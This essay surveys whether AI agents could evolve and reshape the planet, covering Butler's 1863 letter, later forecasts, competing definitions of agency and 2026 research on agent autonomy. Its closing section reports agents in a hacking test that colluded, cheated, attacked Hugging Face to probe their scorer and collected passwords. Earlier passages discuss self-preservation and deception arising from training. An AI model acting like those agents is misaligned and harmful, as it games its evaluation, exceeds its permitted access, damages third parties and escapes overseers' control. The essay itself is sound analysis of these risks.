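# Non-biological intelligent agents on Earth and the course of evolution

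## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A non-biological intelligent agent is a machine or program that chooses actions in pursuit of goals and adjusts them in response to what happens. Until recently, every known intelligent agent on Earth was a living organism or a group of organisms, such as an ant colony or a company. Some biologists and computer scientists now think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is changing that, and that it will affect evolution and the planet itself as well as the economy. The best-known early version of this idea is an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper.

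### Three claims in one

The thesis is that some machines are intelligent agents, that these agents matter on the scale of the planet, and that their presence changes how evolution and the Earth system work. The Earth system is the atmosphere, oceans, land and life taken together.

Agency, effects on the planet and evolution can each occur without the others. A program that plans a journey and finds another route when a train is cancelled is an agent in the plain sense, but it leaves the planet unchanged. Power stations and cargo ships already alter the atmosphere, although they are tools under human direction. A flu virus evolves without having goals, and self-copying software that nobody would call intelligent might do the same. Machine agents could also become capable and very numerous while evolution carries on much as before, because people still decide which ones to build, copy and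 switch off. So a demonstration that AI systems can act on their own is weak evidence that they will evolve, and figures for the electricity they use don't show whether they are agents.

The thesis requires neither consciousness nor superhuman intelligence. Cyanobacteria, which are single cells that cannot think, filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago. Someone who is sure that machines feel nothing and will never outthink the best human minds could still accept all three statements.

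### The terms

"Agent" is used in a broad sense here, and much existing software qualifies. The European AI strategy, quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying AI to Evolutionary Morphology*, defines AI in very similar terms, as systems that analyse their environment and act, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests, some of which only living things would pass.

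In the AI industry, an "AI agent" is an AI model that someone has set up to carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as code or a web browser. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a large-scale example. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, roughly 10,000 agents, running at once, explored different approaches, shared partial findings and built on the promising ones. After about 88 hours they reached their proposed solution, in which a smoothly forced flow breaks down in finite time. They spent another 17 hours formalising it and checking it by computer.

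Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive or how many copies they leave. In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions. Members of the population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). A variant's fitness is its success in leaving copies compared with other variants in the same environment.

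A simple example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a program has two versions, A and B, and A makes up 1% of all copies. In each round, users make three new copies of every A and two of every B, then delete the old ones. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, from 1 to 99 at the start to about 1.3 to 1 after twelve rounds, when A makes up 57% of the population. If A and B were identical, copying one more than the other would not change the population's makeup. If each new copy turned out to be A or B at random, A would lose its gains every round. If users copied both equally often, the ratio would stay at 1 to 99.

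The conditions do not mention DNA because that sum does not involve it. DNA is how cells happen to meet the heredity condition. *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a paper about selection among patterns of neural activity, states that a Darwinian process needs only replicating units, hereditary variation and selection, whatever material it runs in. The paper's example is the mammalian immune system, where cells multiply, vary and compete inside a single body. This is good evidence that the competing units need not be whole organisms, but weaker evidence that DNA is unnecessary, since immune cells carry it too. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a case without DNA, in which an AI device would reproduce if someone simply transferred its algorithms to a new device.

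Most biologists assume that natural selection requires reproduction, but *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, a paper from October 2026, presents simulations in which selection changes a population whose members never reproduce. If that holds up, the theory could also apply to AI systems that persist and change without leaving copies.

A major transition in evolution is a rare change in how life stores and passes on hereditary information, often one in which formerly independent units become parts of a larger one. The usual example is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes that had lived separately fused. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, traces the cells on which all multicellular life depends to that fusion. Mitochondria, which descend from one of the two microbes,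 still divide inside human cells but can no longer live on their own.

The biosphere is all living things on Earth and the environments they inhabit. The technosphere is the worldwide system of machines, buildings and infrastructure, together with the organisations that run them. The technosphere currently needs humans, who are part of the biosphere, to build, repair and steer it, and much of the argument depends on whether that will last.

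### Butler's letter

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, following the vegetable and the animal, and that people were building their own successors. Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, wrote it as a letter signed "Cellarius", which The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published. He predicted that people would, in the course of ages, become the inferior race. Machines would treat people as people now treat horses and dogs, and people would probably live comfortably.

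Butler based the claim on analogies. Machinery had advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, while animals and plants had hardly changed. Machines also seemed to have ancestors. The watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and some machines kept useless parts that marked their descent from an older type. Butler also proposed a mechanism, in which machines' usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals.

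Butler wavered on whether machines could reproduce by themselves. Machines depended on people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and in one passage Butler expected the last of these to remain a human job for ever. Later in the letter, Butler allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, because people had every interest in helping them do so. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and Butler added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

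It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. Butler reused the material in the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), then objected when reviewers took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. The letter's forecast includes no date or measurements, so no evidence could count against it. The letter's lasting contribution is the mechanism it describes. If machines are selected for their usefulness, then people control the selection, as cattle breeders do. Butler worried that people would still make themselves subject to machines through a series of sensible improvements.

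### Two forecasts from the computer age

By the 1980s, it had become possible to attach dates to forecasts of machine intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to equal human abilities within forty years, so by about 2028. He regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit a "postbiological" world with the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

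The argument starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. Culture is stored outside the genes, in brains, libraries and computers, and it has changed faster and faster since the invention of printing. It still needs human bodies to carry it, but machines carry more of it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Moravec called this a genetic takeover.

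Moravec's premise about culture has since gained support. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture has overtaken genetics as the leading force in human evolution, Nautilus reported in September 2025. This supports only the first half of Moravec's argument, because culture can shape human evolution more than genes do and still need people.

Moravec based the date on when enough computing power to match the human brain would become cheap. He compared the human retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations per second, about what one of the best supercomputers of the day could do. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion calculations per second, or ten thousand such supercomputers.

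Moravec (1998) reviewed these predictions in the preface to a later book. In 1978 the estimate had been as little as ten years, given a crash programme. In 1988 it was forty years, on a personal computer costing ten thousand dollars. In 1998 it was still forty years, now on a thousand-dollar machine, so the target date had become ten years later. Most of the near-term predictions had held up, with household robots the big exception. Moravec also expected human reasoning to arrive last, in a fourth generation of robots, after three generations modelled on the lizard, the mouse and the monkey. Instead, it arrived before them. The agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem were software, with no robot body.

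The other forecast was a reply to the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers at a symposium for his sixtieth birthday where their work would lead in fifty to one hundred years. In *Artificial Life*, J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, or between 2040 and 2090 (Farmer and Belin, 1990). They seem to have taken this range from Gell-Mann's question. They also gave a narrower estimate of the middle of the twenty-first century, if only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing. People would design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else.

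To call such things alive, Farmer and Belin needed a test, and they offered a list that they described as incomplete:

- being a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter
- self-reproduction
- a stored description of itself
- metabolism
- responses to the environment
- parts that depend on one another
- stability under small disturbances
- the ability to evolve

Farmer and Belin applied the list of life's properties to the computer viruses of the 1980s, which met every item except perhaps the last two. A random change to a virus's code almost always broke it, and human programmers wrote the new strains. They concluded that life comes in degrees and that the viruses were partly alive.

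Their first reason for expecting more was that somebody would build self-reproducing machines for profit, whether or not scientists studied the subject. They cited a NASA study of aluminium mines on the Moon that would start with 100 tonnes of equipment and copy themselves using what they dug up.

The second reason was the growth of computing power, which had increased about a thousandfold every twenty years. Farmer and Belin estimated that the brain has ten billion neurons, each handling 100 bits per second, and so expected computers to match it around 2025. The estimate is crude, but at that rate of growth an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only twenty years. They added that life does not require as much computing power as a brain has, since a bacterium needs far less.

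They worried more about software, which would have to learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in poorly specified environments. Nobody in 1990 could say how long that would take. Software can now do much of this. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. The agents work within a procedure that researchers designed, so they are not yet the organisms of the forecast, which would reproduce and evolve on their own.

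The most original part of the 1990 paper is its argument that artificial organisms could evolve faster than biological ones. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Giraffes don't inherit traits this way, but culture does work like this, because people pass on what they have learned. Farmer and Belin argued that artificial organisms would too, because their hereditary material would be a file that is easy to read and edit. People would do the editing at first, as they already revise the blueprints of cars, and later the organisms might edit themselves. Each generation could then pass designed improvements directly to the next, without waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

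Lo and Zhao have since turned this argument into mathematics. In their model each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment rewards the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise. A lineage whose members choose the first action with probability *f* loses, in each generation, an expected amount of logarithmic growth equal to

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

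which is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If the environment favours the first action four times in five and the lineage in effect tosses a coin, it grows about 18% less per generation than it could. Lo and Zhao then count the generations that a population needs to shrink this loss after the environment changes. Under selection alone the wait can be arbitrarily long, because it depends on how rare the well-suited individuals were at the start. Inherited learning removes that obstacle. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt faster still, provided that learning is effective enough. If the agents judge their variants by the wrong standard, however, extra search only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner. All this concerns an idealised population. It backs the logic of Farmer and Belin's argument about speed and has no bearing on their dates.

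Farmer and Belin reached a different conclusion from Butler's. They expected artificial life to come whatever anyone did, and thought it might compete with people. They also feared self-reproducing weapons that people could not recall by treaty. But they thought that people would shape the first generations, and that refusing to have anything to do with the project would be "a shallow anthropocentrism".

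### The question in 2026

For decades this remained a topic for roboticists, artificial-life researchers and the occasional independent scientist, such as James Lovelock, whose book *Novacene* (2019) imagined electronic beings sharing the Earth with organic life. It became an active dispute in evolutionary biology in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that current trends in AI may soon produce systems capable of Darwinian evolution, and that this could amount to a major transition. Eörs Szathmáry helped create the theory of major transitions. The paper draws on biology and decades of experiments with evolving programs, and distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and control the copying, much as in Butler's letter, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open competition determines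 success and human control erodes.

Replies followed within months. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcomed the distinction but wanted a measurable point at which regulators should step in. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that, with stakes this high, waiting for the danger to become obvious would be a mistake.

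## Can something that is not alive be an agent?

Boudry and Müller's group disagree partly about biology and partly about what words such as "goal" and "agent" mean. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes two ways of deciding whether a system is an agent. A physiologist looks inside it for the mechanism or organisation that makes action possible. A field biologist who meets an unfamiliar species can only watch and interact with it, and has to judge from its behaviour. Biologists who doubt that machines can be agents usually argue like the physiologist, while AI researchers tend to look at what the system does. The two approaches lead to the same conclusions about people and rocks, but often to different ones about the cases in between.

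### Agency as a property of living things

A trout in a brook holds its place against the current, while the water runs downhill. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) builds its account on this contrast. It defines agency as the activity by which an organism keeps itself alive, defends its relative independence from its surroundings and operates within them. A plant or a sleeping animal qualifies, because staying alive takes constant work. The cells of a resting person turn over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, every hour, and hard exercise can raise this to 30 kilograms. Cells can store only a little ATP, so they have to keep making it.

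Rosslenbroich and colleagues distinguish five levels of agency:

1. keeping the body's basic processes going
2. growing and maturing
3. responding to the surroundings in a direct way, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food
4. choosing between several routes to a goal, as a hunting lion does
5. planning for something outside the present situation, which people do regularly and a few other animals may do a little

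The higher levels depend on the first. A lion that has just eaten does not plan the hunt for the day after tomorrow, but it is still an agent because it is alive. A program that plans a journey has something like the fifth level but lacks the first, so on this account it is not an agent.

The theory of autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self-making") explains why being alive should matter so much. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed it in the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how it works in a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble correctly only in the right chemical conditions. The membrane, which is made of these proteins and fats, maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Each part produces something another part needs, so the cell has to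 keep producing itself or die.

This loop gives the cell goals that nobody assigned to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the loop running, and poison is bad because it stops the loop. A thermostat has no comparable goals of its own. It lasts about as long in a room at 5 degrees as in one at 20, and the difference matters only to the people in the room.

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues turned this idea into a definition that both biologists and AI researchers now use. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises it as three conditions: an agent is distinct from its environment, can start actions itself, and has goals that guide its behaviour. Software can meet that version fairly easily. The original wording, which Wong quotes, makes the last condition stricter by requiring that the norms an agent follows come from what it needs to survive.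 Much of the argument about AI depends on whether a definition keeps that requirement.

Jaeger concludes that artificial "agents" only imitate agency. An organism sets its own goals because it makes itself, whereas people supply a program's objective, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger applies this even to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue it, a task their makers chose. Jaeger also argues that computers keep software separate from hardware, while in a cell the two are inseparable because the enzymes that read the genome are themselves produced by reading it. Finally, organisms live in a "large world" of vague and ambiguous problems, while algorithms work in a small one where someone has already defined every problem.

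Recent developments have weakened the claim about small worlds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes how AI agents now take loosely worded instructions and work out what to do, even with tools and in settings for which nobody gave them a complete model. Software is separate from hardware, but this mainly makes programs easy to copy and move, and it is hard to see why that should prevent them from acting. The argument about the origin of goals is much stronger, because it does not depend on how capable AI becomes. A program could outperform every human expert and still have only the goals that people had given it, directly or indirectly.

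Jaeger accepts that software can simulate self-producing processes, but expects such simulations to remain incomplete and finds nothing of the kind in current AI. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, suggest how to recognise a machine with goals of its own. They distinguish a reward, which a designer defines, from a "concern", which matters to the system because of how the system is organised. To count as a concern, a variable has to help keep the system working, constrain its actions in several areas, leave the system vulnerable when disturbed, and change with the system's own history. Labelling the variable "energy" or "pain" is not enough. An AI agent that had to earn the money for its computing time, and stopped when the money ran out, would come closer to having a concern than one with a simulated hunger meter. Even then, Yin and Wu would call the concern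 functional and leave open whether the system experienced anything.

One weakness of the biological view is that it can exclude machines by definition. Rosslenbroich and colleagues include the word "organism" in their definition of agency, so no machine could qualify, whatever it did. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that accounts which treat agency as a basic property of life risk leaving its origin in simpler matter unexplained. They also object to the view that anything that keeps returning to a preferred state has a goal, because a flame or a hurricane might then qualify. In their theory, agency begins when a self-maintaining system takes possible futures into account in adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings, and they want experiments to establish where that happens. They agree that a thermostat's purpose comes from its user and an organism's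 from within, but they do not think this difference alone can separate every organism from every possible machine.

### Agency as what a system does

The functional view disregards what a system is made of. Its best-known defender was the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do. One can work from its physics, from its design, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett called the last the intentional stance. A thermostat's design is so simple that assuming it has desires adds almost nothing to the prediction. But nobody can predict what a large language model will do by tracing its billions of parameters, and a programmer can often predict a coding agent's next step by assuming that it is trying to make the failing test pass.

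Under the intentional stance, whether something is an agent depends partly on whether observers find it useful to treat it as one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people readily see intentions even in very simple non-human things that move in certain ways. Describing a system as if it had intentions is therefore not evidence that it has them.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing for agency by experiment rather than relying on an observer's impression. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water, but it would not change if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if it learned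 that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

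0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenters change the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well at first, with a 70% success rate, but it would go on turning right. Watching the two mice in the original set-up could not tell them apart. Only the change shows which one was choosing its action for the sake of the cheese.

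By this test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat and its designers together do pass, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, because only the training process adapts.

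Language models complicate that verdict. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation so far without changing its parameters. An AI agent can read that a command has failed or a manual has changed, and try something else. This is adaptation after training, although it may be lost when the session ends.

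Other recent definitions from AI research set out longer lists of conditions:

- Miehling and colleagues require a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes.
- *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, goals that adapt to circumstances, and an awareness of the system's own state that persists between interactions. A basic chatbot fails.
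- Foster lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and an open environment, and adds that the system must work out its course of action for itself. Software that applies a procedure which a developer wrote in advance does not count, however long it runs unattended.
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven earlier definitions and turn the common elements into scales of autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and generality.

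None of these definitions requires a system to choose its own ultimate goals. Miehling and colleagues say explicitly that their definition covers freedom to choose the means to a given end, and they treat freedom to choose the ends as a stronger condition. Jaeger grants that software can select among tasks without direct human intervention, so the two sides agree more than their different terms suggest.

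The functional tests also have problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) shows that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one description of a system but not in another that is essentially the same causal model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every definition of agency faces a version of this difficulty, because someone has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, under a loose enough definition of a goal, a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal has one.

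Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop Dennett's idea into a rule for choosing between descriptions, by preferring the one that predicts or explains the most. With such a rule, agency need not be a matter of taste. For an AI agent, the most important choice may be where to draw the boundary of the system being tested. It could contain the language model alone, the model with its tools and memory, or all of these plus the person who gives the instructions, and one of these systems may pass a test that another fails.

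### Does software have goals?

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that the word "goal" means something very different for evolved creatures than for software. Evolved creatures have drives that hold across situations and are bound up with a sense of self and an urge to survive, while software has narrow, context-dependent targets that people have programmed into it. Boudry writes that these systems will just sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

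Something can have a stake in an outcome without being conscious. Boudry's example is a moth whose wing markings deceive predators. The moth does not know it is deceiving them, but it has a stake because genes for good markings become more common. A language model in use has no such stake in "deceiving" a user, because its success does not affect whether it leaves copies. For Boudry, interests therefore come from a history of selection, while in the theory of autopoiesis they come from self-production. By either criterion, moths have interests and today's software does not, but the two could give different answers for a program that evolved without having to maintain itself.

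The argument is convincing about survival but weaker about goals in general. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to how well its outputs score, so a model can acquire tendencies that no programmer wrote and nobody wanted. Müller and colleagues make this point in replying that deception already emerges from training. It is misleading to call such a tendency "programmed", even though it serves no interest of the model's own.

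Boudry also quotes an opposing view from the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about advanced AI. In a reply to Séb Krier of Google, the group defended talk of AI drives and motivations, arguing that people inside the leading AI companies also talk this way because it is "useful and predictive". This is Dennett's argument, and it depends on whether the predictions are accurate.

Such predictions are much easier to make about animals. People know roughly what a dog wants, so they can infer from its behaviour where it believes its food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that researchers are often unsure what a language model wants, if anything, or what it believes, so several combinations of belief and desire may fit the same behaviour. Experiments can narrow the options. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness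 in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to reach a target on a grid with obstacles. The agent coped with intermediate goals and with changes to the grid that left it equally difficult. But irrelevant features that resembled goals also influenced it, which would not be expected if it simply wanted to reach the target.

Another approach is to look for goals inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding model on 253 tasks of two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. It defined a goal as a state that the model forms before it acts, can carry out in different ways, and keeps while it acts. It found a likely candidate in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that a language model uses to fetch information from earlier text.

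The researchers could translate these outputs into plain descriptions of what the model was about to do. The descriptions were right about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time at the indentation of the new line, just before the step began. When the researchers copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same step in C++, with an average success rate of about 87% when the outputs came from the indentation. So the model was following something more abstract than a memorised string of symbols.

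These results partly support the AI Futures Project, because the internal state exists before the action, predicts it and helps to cause it. They also partly support Boudry, because the model does not seem to carry the goal forward in a lasting memory. According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, it keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far and does what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. Models of this size also did not reliably pursue a goal past unexpected obstacles. The goals in these experiments steered the model's behaviour, but they were literally assigned, since they came from the text of its task.

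### Were organisms ever the only agents?

Companies and states pursue aims, make plans and revise them when circumstances change, yet neither is an organism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a large literature on group agency, which covers groups from ant colonies to corporate boards. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, because a group's judgments can differ from those of its members.

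A company might have three directors who will build a new factory only if demand is strong, the site is suitable and the loan is affordable. One director doubts the demand, another doubts the site and the third doubts the loan, but each accepts the other two points. If they vote on the three questions separately, each passes two to one, and the company builds the factory. Yet every director, deciding alone, would have rejected it. To predict what the company will do, an observer needs to know its voting rules as well as its directors' opinions.

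If early states count, non-living agents of a kind are thousands of years old. They do not refute the biological view, because companies and states consist of people, and every vote, signature and delivery needed a living person who could refuse or resign. A defender of that view can say that a company gets its agency from its members, much as Jaeger says that software acts only on behalf of someone else. But machine agents would be new in having working parts that are not alive. People carry out a company's decisions step by step, while an AI agent may take a goal from a person and return a result with no human choice in between.

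### Four cases

We can now compare the definitions by applying them to a thermostat, a bacterium, a company and an AI agent that has spent a day looking for a fault in a large program. The bacterium is harder to classify than it looks. Suppose a chemist replaces its food with a substance that triggers the same receptors but provides no energy. A bacterium that steered by those receptors alone would keep swimming towards the useless substance, just as a thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Real bacteria do somewhat better because the state of the cell's metabolism also affects its steering, as Rosslenbroich and colleagues report. Adapting fully would take generations of natural selection, which shapes the bacterium's responses as designers shape the thermostat's.

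| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company | AI agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects actions for a goal and adjusts them | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces and maintains itself (Rosslenbroich and colleagues, Jaeger) | No | Yes | No, but its members do | No |
| Attributing goals helps to predict it (Dennett) | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with errors |
| Would act differently if its actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Only with its designers | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it can observe the effects |
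| Has lasting effects, adaptive goals and a memory of its state (*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted*) | No | Roughly | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a memory |
| Works out new courses of action (Foster) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat comes last on almost every test because, according to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), it compares the temperature with a setting and can never revise what it does. The results differ most for the bacterium and the AI agent. Biologists treat the bacterium as the model case, but it relies on a small evolved repertoire and so fails Foster's test, which was not designed with microbes in mind. The AI agent passes Foster's test but fails the biologists'. These results are compatible if "agent" can mean more than one thing. The bacterium has its own goal but few ways to pursue it, while the AI agent has many ways to pursue a goal that came from someone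 else.

Evolution and changes to the planet can both happen without agents, so calling something non-living an agent does not change forecasts about either. Boudry denies that AI systems have drives like those of living things, but still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents because they, like a virus, could do great harm without wanting anything.

The forecasts do depend on how a system behaves when nobody is directing it. If Boudry is right, an AI system without instructions does nothing, so it will not gather resources or protect itself for its own sake. On the functional view, a system that plans ahead may find that it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off or it runs out of computing power. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that many different goals would lead a capable agent to preserve itself and acquire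 resources. Such an agent would protect itself even without an urge to survive, as long as surviving helped it complete its task.

How long this behaviour would last depends on where the goal came from. Self-protection that serves a task should end when the task does, or when someone changes the instructions. An evolved drive would persist after the task ended, and the system's copies would inherit it. Boudry accepts that software could acquire such drives, but only after a very long period of reproduction and selection in the wild.

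## How far can AI systems act and persist without people?

An AI agent that protects itself in order to finish a task still needs a computer to run on, and people supply the computer. Acting without instructions at each step is different from staying in existence without human labour. A desert cactus can survive without human labour but can hardly act on its own. An AI agent can spend the night repairing a program, choosing which files to open without being told, but it stops as soon as someone cuts the power. There is good evidence from 2026 on acting without instructions, while most of the argument about survival without human labour rests on engineering estimates and economic models.

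### Working without step-by-step instructions

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, the long computation in which a model learns, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

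Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these figures describe delegated work, not research as a whole. OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers who have learned what agents do well will give them more of those tasks, and the success rate will go up even if the model stays the same. Agents also need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

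Success on single tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent could work alone. If each task depends on the one before and the agent succeeds at each 46% of the time, it has about a 10% chance (0.46³) of completing three in a row and about a 1 in 2,400 chance of completing ten. If it noticed every failure and could retry each task once, its chance of completing three would be about 36%. An agent's ability to notice its mistakes may therefore matter as much for unattended work as its ability to do the tasks.

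Google DeepMind's figures on code show a similar gap between doing work and being in charge of it. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code by September 2026, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes from start to finish, up from 7.5% in April. The rest needed a person's edits, and a person checked every change before release. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026).

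People also still choose most of what to try. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. This had begun to change with GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later. Infobae reports that one researcher credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and that another's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

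Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested inventiveness more directly for the research organisation Epoch AI. They asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, although they had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. These results are early and cover only one technique.

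Agents can speed up research a great deal even while people make the decisions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Google DeepMind's internal index rose about 30% faster after April 2026 than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The companies may differ, or the two measures may not be comparable. Either way, faster progress at a laboratory is weak evidence that its agents could run it without people.

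### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, and meant each agent to work alone. Without being asked, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote after its staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

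The agents apparently wanted a passing score. Some of the test's 898 tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but reasoned that the automatic scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and to a much lesser extent to steal answers. In fact, the scorer never checked how answers were obtained, and the attack gained the agents nothing.

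The group became loosely organised. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined anyway. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. If agents take on goals from one another, ending one agent's task may not end the pursuit of its goal, or the self-protection that serves it.

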